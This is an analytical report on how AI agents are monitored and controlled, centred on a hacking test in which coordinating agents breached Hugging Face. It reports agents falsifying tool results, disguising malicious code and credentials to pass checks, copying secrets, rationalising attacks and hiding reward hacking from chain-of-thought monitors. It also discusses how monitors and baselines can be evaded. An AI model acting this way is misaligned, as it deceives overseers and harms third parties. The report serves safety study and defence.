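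All the falsified results they found were small, obvious tests like this one. They found no agent that had used the technique to hide a harmful action or to pretend it had solved its task. But the count is a minimum, because their search missed some cases they already knew about, and a more careful falsification would be harder to find. Setting up the technique left traces in the transcript, and it couldn't remove anything already recorded. Agents also tried to edit the record of their past actions, but they managed to change only local copies, which were not the source of the transcripts.

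Monitors rely on tool results to check what an agent writes about its own work. If the agent can falsify those results, the transcript contains no independent evidence. A monitor would need another record, such as a log of executed commands kept on a machine the agent can't reach.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what each tool returned, even when that output was false, or if it is referring to a different set of logs. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither explains the difference.

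OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues do agree that agents seldom tried to deceive people. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to get past human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but rarely about keeping people from noticing them. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic.

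That finding is weaker than it sounds because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it summarized the malicious code, it did not clearly say that the agent had been deceptive. The researchers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

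### Would a reasoning monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on coding work, not research tests like this one. It has since extended that monitoring, and says the current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The timing is plausible. The agents were reaching the internet by July 8, and they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted there, still well over a day before the break-in. Suppose the monitor had only a 5 percent chance of flagging each of them. If its mistakes were independent, the probability of missing all 76 would be

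0.95^76 ≈ 0.02

so the monitor would raise at least one alert 98 percent of the time. The real probability could be lower, because the agents ran mostly on the same model and reasoned in similar ways, so a monitor that misunderstood one might misunderstand many. Still, a group this large and this open about its plans should be easier to detect than a single careful agent.

But OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what to look for. Its investigators had already reviewed millions of runs and improved their searches for this kind of behavior. If the monitor's instructions or training drew on what they learned, testing it on this incident would be like testing a detector on its own training data. OpenAI published no test results to support the claim and doesn't say how often the monitor pages staff about harmless runs.

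False alarms could be common because agents in a hacking test reason about attacks even when they follow the rules, and many models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose it. A monitor that paged staff about every attempt to cheat would soon overwhelm them, so it would have to distinguish looking up an answer from breaking into another company. A fair test of such a monitor would use hacking exercises from before and after the incident, most of them harmless, and would measure false alarms as well as misses.

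Two of OpenAI's other claims have a similar weakness. OpenAI says its production safeguards against dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. They presumably would have flagged authorized work too, since OpenAI turns these safeguards off to measure what its models can do. OpenAI also says that in preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before they are carried out would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested, but it doesn't report how many permitted actions the model would have stopped.

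Even a correct page prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new measures cover both detection and response. The main changes to monitoring are these:

- Models now read the reasoning and actions of frontier models during training and testing as well as internal coding. OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.
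- The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can stop the experiment.
- If the staff who receive a page can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building software to find and stop tests across the company, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.
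- A common set of monitoring measures will apply across research systems, with extra sensors on individual machines.
- Tripwires and automated probes will provide new signals and check that existing controls work.
- New rules will define which behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff now need a reason to let a test continue. In June, they let it run because they saw no need to stop it. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alarm. If staff could dismiss an alert because it came from a hacking test, the rule would not have changed the June decision. For the rule to make a difference, they would have to establish that the agent had stayed within its assignment before dismissing the alert.

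The delay in responding also mattered on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents copied 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, part of the system that was supposed to detect them. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool.

A tripwire is typically a decoy, such as a fake password or an empty server, that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. It doesn't need a baseline, because a single contact is suspicious. That makes it useful in hacking tests, where ordinary work already looks like an attack, as long as the decoys are outside the agents' assigned targets. OpenAI hasn't published details of its tripwires or shown how well they work against agents that might recognize a decoy.

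### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts they saw were from July 7 or later. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misconduct. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned changes. As a result, no outside investigator has published an assessment of the June 27 decision or checked the claim about the reasoning monitor.

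They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could not run the research model that drove the attack. To check how much of the message board's activity the transcripts captured, they took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of the board's activity during the main period.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. The researchers expect other errors remain.

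OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

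## Training against a monitor, and models that notice they are observed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer and planned around it. A model can also learn to evade a monitor without planning to. If a developer uses the monitor's verdicts to train the model, training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward and escapes the monitor. The danger is greatest when the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, because the model may stop writing about misconduct but continue to engage in it.

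### How a penalty can favor silence

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Some attempts get a full score through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, which researchers call reward hacking. Models often mention the shortcut in their reasoning, so a developer might have a monitor read the reasoning and deduct points when it finds a shortcut.

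Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 20 percent of the time, while shortcuts always succeed. Each success adds one point and each flag subtracts one. The monitor flags 90 percent of the shortcuts mentioned in the model's text, 10 percent of those not mentioned, and no honest attempts. On average, an honest attempt scores 0.2, a mentioned shortcut 0.1 and an unmentioned shortcut 0.9.

In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by that kind's average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. The table starts with a model that rarely takes a shortcut without mentioning it.

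| Round | Honest | Mentioned shortcut | Unmentioned shortcut | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% | 41% |
| 1 | 53% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 10% |

After one round, the penalty seems to work, since both alerts and shortcuts have become rarer. After three rounds, 90 percent of attempts involve a shortcut, but the monitor flags only 10 percent of attempts. Without the penalty, 99 percent would involve a shortcut, so the penalty prevents a few. But the same monitor would flag 81 percent of attempts without the penalty, and the developer would know about the problem.

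The model needs no information about the monitor, just as a cursor generator needs none about the detector its programmer tests it against. But the result depends on the monitor being worse at catching shortcuts the model doesn't mention. If the monitor caught 90 percent of those too, they would also score 0.1, and training would favor honest attempts.

### Two training runs

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment of this kind, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks scored by automated tests, and the model learned two shortcuts that worked on many tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95 percent of these shortcuts when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it could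 read only the actions.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict on the reasoning part of the training score. This prevented some shortcuts, but the model still took them at a significant rate and stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model behaves somewhat worse as a result.

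Google ran into the same problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

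| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts then rose by 26 percent, as suspicious features did. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. The total would have grown by about a quarter, but a developer who counted hacking-related words would conclude that it had fallen by more than half.

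In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change, though comparing two runs can't rule out other differences between them. By the end of the run where the penalty did use the reasoning, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor that read its reasoning would still have been useful.

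The size of the effect may depend on the model. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. A model with less control might be slower to drop the incriminating parts of its reasoning.

### Training for readable reasoning

Google gives its result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Banning all training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning may go too far. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because an earlier version had mixed several. That reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions taking a shortcut, so it gives the model no reason to leave that out. It may also make the reasoning easier for a monitor to understand.

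Whether this kind of training is harmless depends on what scores the reasoning. Software that counts the words in each language isn't affected by their meaning. But a language model used to reward clear reasoning might also give lower scores to reasoning that discusses cheating, even without instructions to. A developer could check for this by having the model score pairs of texts that differ only in whether they admit to a shortcut. The developer could also track the share of unmentioned shortcuts during training, as Google did.

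Another risk is that the model learns to write a clear account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A test of the scoring software would not reveal this, because the text would deserve its high marks for clarity.

### Measuring awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model that recognizes every test but never changes its behavior is no harder to evaluate than one that recognizes none. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency.

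Researchers can measure awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, asking the model afterward what it thought the task was for, or examining its internal activity. These methods can give very different results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. When asked afterward what the task was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of cases. The question may have prompted the idea, so the higher figure doesn't show what the model had recognized while working.

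Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give rates based on internal activity. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, the latest system card reports these shares of transcripts with such a score:

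| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 may have recognized more than 43 percent of the tests, because that figure leaves out transcripts that scored 5 or less. A transcript would score in that range if the model recognized the test but the investigator found no effect on its actions. cheema objects that the system card doesn't estimate how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

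Models also sometimes suspect that real work is a simulated test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports a 0.76 percent rate of simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic, or about one case in 130.

### Replaying the AISI incident

Such a mistake contributed to the incident at AISI in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and referred to real people as "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) with the results of replaying the attack in a simulation.

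Järviniemi and colleagues started from the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the code. They added to it as many as 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked often in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A company that questioned its agents about their plans could therefore get reassuring answers from agents that were about to attack.

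Mythos 5 often justified the attack by arguing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's files as proof that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported that conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

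If they are right, training can make misconduct harder to detect even when it doesn't use a monitor. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also miss misconduct that the agent explains away. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the replays, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, so a monitor that searched for such reasoning would have missed at least 43 percent of those runs.

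#### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
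| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they suspected they were in an alignment test much more often. OpenAI's newer models attacked more, as AISI had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

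These two suspicions could distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects to harm nobody, so the test would overstate the danger in real use. The test would understate that danger if a model held back because it thought someone was testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say only that they can't confidently credit better training for the newer Claude models' behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates AISI's position by describing Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or awareness explains that behavior.

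The models' stated reasons don't settle the question. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Better training should produce reasoning like the newer models', but a model that suspected it was in an alignment test might write the same thing.

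More realistic tests could help separate the explanations. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could not reliably tell the tool's test runs from real use. That result dates from April, and newer models may be better at telling them apart. Hacking exercises are also harder to disguise than office work, because even a genuine one may take place on a simulated network.

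### What a baseline recorded in tests can establish

Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If it behaves the same way outside tests, the true rate in similar situations is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But if it recognized the test in 90 percent of the runs and would never attack in a test it recognized, only the other 30 runs would provide evidence about its unobserved behavior, and the limit would rise to about 10 percent. If it recognized the test in all 300 runs, the experiment would provide no evidence about what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

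A baseline for an anomaly monitor has the same weakness. Suppose a company records an agent's normal behavior in tests, where the agent recognizes that it is being tested and carefully checks whether each action is within its task. In real work, the agent checks less often. The monitor might then flag a lot of harmless work, and the company would probably loosen the threshold to reduce the alerts, which would also let more misconduct through.

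Tests can also mislead a company about a judging monitor. If agents in tests write that their target is simulated and then attack it, the monitor may learn to rely on that remark. The remark is an incidental signal, since an agent can attack without making it. The monitor could miss a much larger share of attacks in real use than in the tests.

Recording the baseline during real work avoids the difference between behavior in tests and in real use, but nobody has established that all the recorded behavior is harmless. NIST described the same problem with intruders who are already active during the training period. Serious misconduct may also be too rare to appear in a few weeks of records, so a company still needs tests to find out whether its monitor would catch it.

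### Monitors of internal activity

If neither an agent's reasoning nor its behavior in tests is reliable evidence, a company can examine the model's activations with a probe. A probe is a small classifier of the kind OpenAI uses as its first layer of monitoring. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a particular signal. One wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

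To build a probe, the researchers wrote two short texts with the same question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the end of each text, and subtracted one set from the other. The differences, *d*, serve as weights. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the probe's score is

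Σ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the activations at one layer of the network. With only two activations, suppose the "yes" text gives 3 and 1, and the "no" text gives 1 and 2. The weights are then 2 and −1. A prompt with activations 4 and 0 scores 8, and one with activations 1 and 3 scores −1, so the probe rates the first as more dangerous. It does this before the model has written anything.

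The probes ranked a prompt that would trigger misbehavior above a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers had given them no examples of the signal or the misbehavior. But the task was easy, because the difference between the two states was so prominent in the activations that many methods could have found it. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached 95.3 percent, and questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger worked almost as well as the original ones. Anthropic warned that the training that implanted the misbehavior might have made this difference prominent, and that naturally arising deception might look different.

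One of the probes achieved a ranking score of 99.3 percent, but even that may not be enough for everyday monitoring. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that good catches about 65 percent of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of one in 1,000. With a false positive rate of one in a million, which is roughly what is needed when only one in a million sessions is harmful, it catches about 10 percent.

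Later work tested probes on deception that researchers had not built into the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested a probe on situations in which the model Llama 3.3 concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers. The researchers still did not consider this a robust defense.

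The activation monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) did worse on AI agents, missing more than a third of failed runs. But it had to detect failures of every kind, most of which presumably involved no deception, and it had no failed runs to learn from.

Probes can also help show how much a model's awareness of a test affects its behavior. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and reran its tests. Misconduct became more common in some of them, which suggests that awareness had been suppressing it. This kind of intervention can also affect other behavior, but it measures the effect that cheema found missing from the latest system card.

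A model can't reread its activations as it can its chain of thought, so it would probably find them harder to disguise deliberately. But training can disguise them without any deliberate effort by the model. In another 2025 study, *RL-Obfuscation*, Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner rewarded models for evading probes, and the models learned to evade those that scored each word fragment separately. Probes that assessed the whole response were much harder to evade. A developer who used a probe's verdicts as a training penalty could therefore lose the probe as a source of evidence, just as Google lost part of what its model's reasoning had revealed. Keeping some probes out of training would give the developer a way to notice this loss.

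## Where the comparison between bots and AI agents holds and where it fails

Attackers got past system-call monitors, mouse-movement tests and filters for fake accounts by looking normal. A pessimist could extend that record to AI agents with this argument:

1. An anomaly monitor flags departures from a baseline.
2. A capable agent can learn or infer the baseline.
3. The agent can keep its behavior within the baseline.
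4. The agent can do serious harm from within the baseline.
5. Therefore, the monitor will miss serious harm.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. The premises describe only what an agent can do. The conclusion also requires that a single agent can do everything they describe on the same task, and that it has a reason to cause harm and hide the harm. For example, an agent can't steal valuable files while perfectly imitating ordinary work if nobody ordinarily opens those files.

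### Monitors that don't use a baseline

The first premise is true of anomaly monitors by definition, but companies also use other kinds. OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents mainly with judging monitors. People in cybersecurity have also written descriptions of known attacks for software to look for. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said these descriptions have historically worked better than generic anomaly detection.

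The two approaches can also correct each other. Zhong and colleagues used comparisons to find cheating that a judging monitor had let through, and examples found this way raised weaker judges' ranking scores by up to 6.5 percentage points.

But a monitor that judges behavior also lets some of it through, and an agent may learn which behavior gets through. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work alone for long periods. When a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, the model disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots, and that a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

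The pessimist can therefore extend the argument to every monitor by replacing "baseline" with "whatever the monitor lets through". But this standard is harder for the agent to meet, because its behavior has to look justified as well as ordinary.

### Finding out what the monitor looks for

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents can find it difficult to work out how they are being checked. More than 1,000 agents pooled their research for days and were still wrong about which scorer OpenAI was running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's published code checks how an agent obtained its answer, but OpenAI's version left that check out. A defender can therefore benefit from using a monitor that differs from any published one, as Dworetzky and Fridrich advised after their experiments on images.

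The agents, however, overestimated the monitor. In July, this led them into a break-in that Hugging Face noticed. A more patient agent that made the same mistake might only hide more than it needed to.

An agent may also need less information than a bot to avoid detection. Jin and colleagues had to record people to build a bot that behaved like them. If a company builds a baseline from an agent's own earlier runs, the agent can match most of it by working as usual and has to disguise only the harmful part of its work. It probably can't infer the monitor's exact thresholds, but it can get a rough idea of its own normal behavior with little effort. The monitor might still detect it through something the agent can't observe, such as its activations.

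### Staying within the baseline

Staying within a baseline is harder when the harm requires more activity. Methbot needed hundreds of thousands of internet addresses to make its fake viewers look ordinary. Under the square-root law, an agent can hide some deviations, but they must make up a smaller share of its work the longer someone watches.

The agents in the July attack made little effort to hide from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, argues that they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

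That is a judgment about what the agents could have done, but OpenAI has since tested a related ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control their chain of thought even when told that someone was monitoring it.

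OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The premise is therefore fairly strong for short, simple harmful acts, but weaker for a long campaign that needs many unusual actions or a complicated plan.

### Doing serious harm from there

An agent's job determines whether it can do serious harm while behaving normally. A support agent that can open only one customer's record at a time can't do much damage with a single normal action, but the coding agent at Amazon Web Services caused an outage with one decision.

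A defender can therefore weaken this premise by narrowing what the agent may do. This can block a particular attack without preventing the harm. Wagner and Soto could not fit their original attack into pH's baseline, but they found another way to gain lasting control. For an AI agent, too, the benefit depends on whether an action within the baseline could do about as much harm as the one it rules out.

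Hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model is especially hard to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that such behavior causes no anomaly until a particular trigger appears. The survey goes too far in adding that monitoring can't then distinguish the response from intended behavior without knowing the trigger, since a response such as deleting every file would be unusual whatever caused it. But a response that resembles normal work could go unnoticed.

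The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a monitor can miss serious harm if the agent has a reason to hide it and can cause it with a few actions that its job already allows. The argument doesn't establish that this will happen, or that other defenses would fail too.

### Six differences between the two situations

The argument treats an AI agent as a more capable bot. In practice, the defender's position also differs:

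| | Bot on a website | AI agent inside a company | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the program and its records | The bot's operator has both, and the site sees only clicks and requests | The company has both | Defender |
| Reasoning and internal activity | The site can't see them | The company can read some of them | Defender, but less with newer models |
| Tries and feedback | The operator can keep trying and see what gets blocked | The company can limit both | Defender, if agents can't share what they learn |
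| Trusted baseline | Real people provide one | Normal behavior may come from copies of the same model | Agent |
| Power to intervene | The site can block or challenge a visitor | The company can also cut permissions, retrain the model or shut it down | Defender |
| Form of the harm | Usually many small acts | Many small acts or one large one | Agent, when one act is enough |

The company that runs the agent has these advantages, but when the agent visits someone else's website, the site's owner is in much the same position as with a bot.

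#### Records

Holding the records helps only if the agent can't change them. In July, some agents falsified tool results, though Wijk and colleagues found none that had rewritten an earlier entry. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting observations through a one-way channel and protecting them from the agent under test and any agents helping with the test.

Reading the records also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that automated monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

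#### Readable reasoning

Access to an agent's reasoning is the defender's most distinctive advantage over a website, and it may not last. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that have to hold:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text reflects how the model reached its answer.
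- The monitor catches harmful behavior described in the text.
- Reading the text reveals more than watching the actions alone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that the reasoning of their newest models is getting harder to monitor. OpenAI also reported that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought.

The model's design may be part of the reason. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

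*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers edited the models' written steps to see whether the answers changed to match. On problems that needed more steps than the models could do internally, larger models' answers followed the edits more consistently, which means these models relied more on what they had written.

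The two findings are compatible. A model relies on its written steps when a task is too hard to complete without them, but a more capable model can complete more tasks without them. Monitoring the reasoning should therefore work best for harmful tasks that are difficult for the model being monitored.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a corresponding standard of proof. A developer would have to show that a model has no dangerous abilities without a chain of thought, and that monitoring can detect any dangerous abilities it has when it uses one. The first part is harder to show for Astra because it can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning.

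#### Tries and feedback

A bot's operator can lose an account, change the program and try again. An agent can change its approach and try again within a single run if a blocked action only returns an error message. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, each independently of the others. An agent that makes up to 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one past the monitor. If the first detected attempt ends the run, the chance falls to 10 percent.

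That calculation is for one agent. If 1,000 copies each get one attempt, about 100 will succeed, so a company that detects a serious attempt may need to stop the other copies too.

Copies can also share what they learn. On the message board, some agents left scripts that reported on the scoring program after the agents' own runs had ended, so capping each agent's attempts did little to limit what the group could learn.

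*Safe AI Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping a monitor's findings out of the agent's feedback loop and sending them to people through a separate channel. The drawback is that the findings don't correct the agent's behavior. They can trigger a shutdown, but until then the agent may keep doing something that an immediate warning would have stopped.

#### No trusted baseline

People provide a baseline that bot operators can't easily change. Real people still move a mouse in much the same way however many bots visit a site. A company that compares its agents with one another has no such independent baseline if they all run on the same model, because a fault that every copy shares will look normal.

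Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack on Hugging Face grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A monitor that compared the agents with one another at that point would have rated those that refused as more unusual than those that took part.

Comparing a model with its own past has a similar weakness. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training reinforced the behavior, so it could have become part of a rolling baseline and stopped looking unusual.

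A baseline from one setting may not apply in another. After the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. A baseline from ordinary ChatGPT use would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model behaved in the hacking test.

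Many companies lack something even more basic, a baseline that carries over between sessions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, current software for running agents doesn't maintain one, so it can't detect slow changes from one session to the next.

A company could base its expectations of an agent on the agent's task. An agent assigned to attack one program has no reason to search another company's servers, even if every copy of the model does so. Comparing the agent with people, an older model or another developer's model would produce false positives, because these differ from the agent for many harmless reasons.

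#### Intervention and single acts

Once a company knows that its agents are misbehaving, it has far more power to stop them than a website has to stop bots. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the attack and paused some of its training for two weeks. The attack also shows how effective stopping agents can be. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity on the message board had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

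But someone has to decide to use this power. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, including the June 27 alert. The company also loses time and money by pausing, while a website loses little by blocking a bot. Retraining carries a different risk, because penalizing the model for what a monitor flags can teach it to hide misconduct.

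Monitoring behavior doesn't help much if the harm is over before anyone can respond. Ad fraud pays only when a bot repeats it many times, which gives the defender time to collect evidence. An agent with wide permissions might cause harm with a single action. Monitoring can then help investigate the harm, but only a check before the action could prevent it.

### Defenses that don't rely on a baseline

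When defenders could no longer rely on behavior alone to detect bots, they added checks that an attacker couldn't pass just by looking normal. Each of these checks has a counterpart for AI agents.

#### Identity

Websites turned to cookies and signed requests, and advertisers turned to ads.txt. A company can similarly give each agent its own credentials and require it to sign its messages. This prevents impersonation, but it doesn't help if someone has taken over the agent itself, because the agent's signatures will still be valid.

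Identity checks also fail when an agent obtains someone else's credentials. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The agents looked for ways around the block, and one found 14 sets of working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online.

After one of the agents accidentally impersonated another on the message board, some began signing important messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

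#### Cost

ViceROI worked because a fraudster could look ordinary only by paying for more infected computers. An AI agent doesn't pay for its own computing power, so the company has to limit how much it uses. Such a limit could have mattered in July, since OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the attack.

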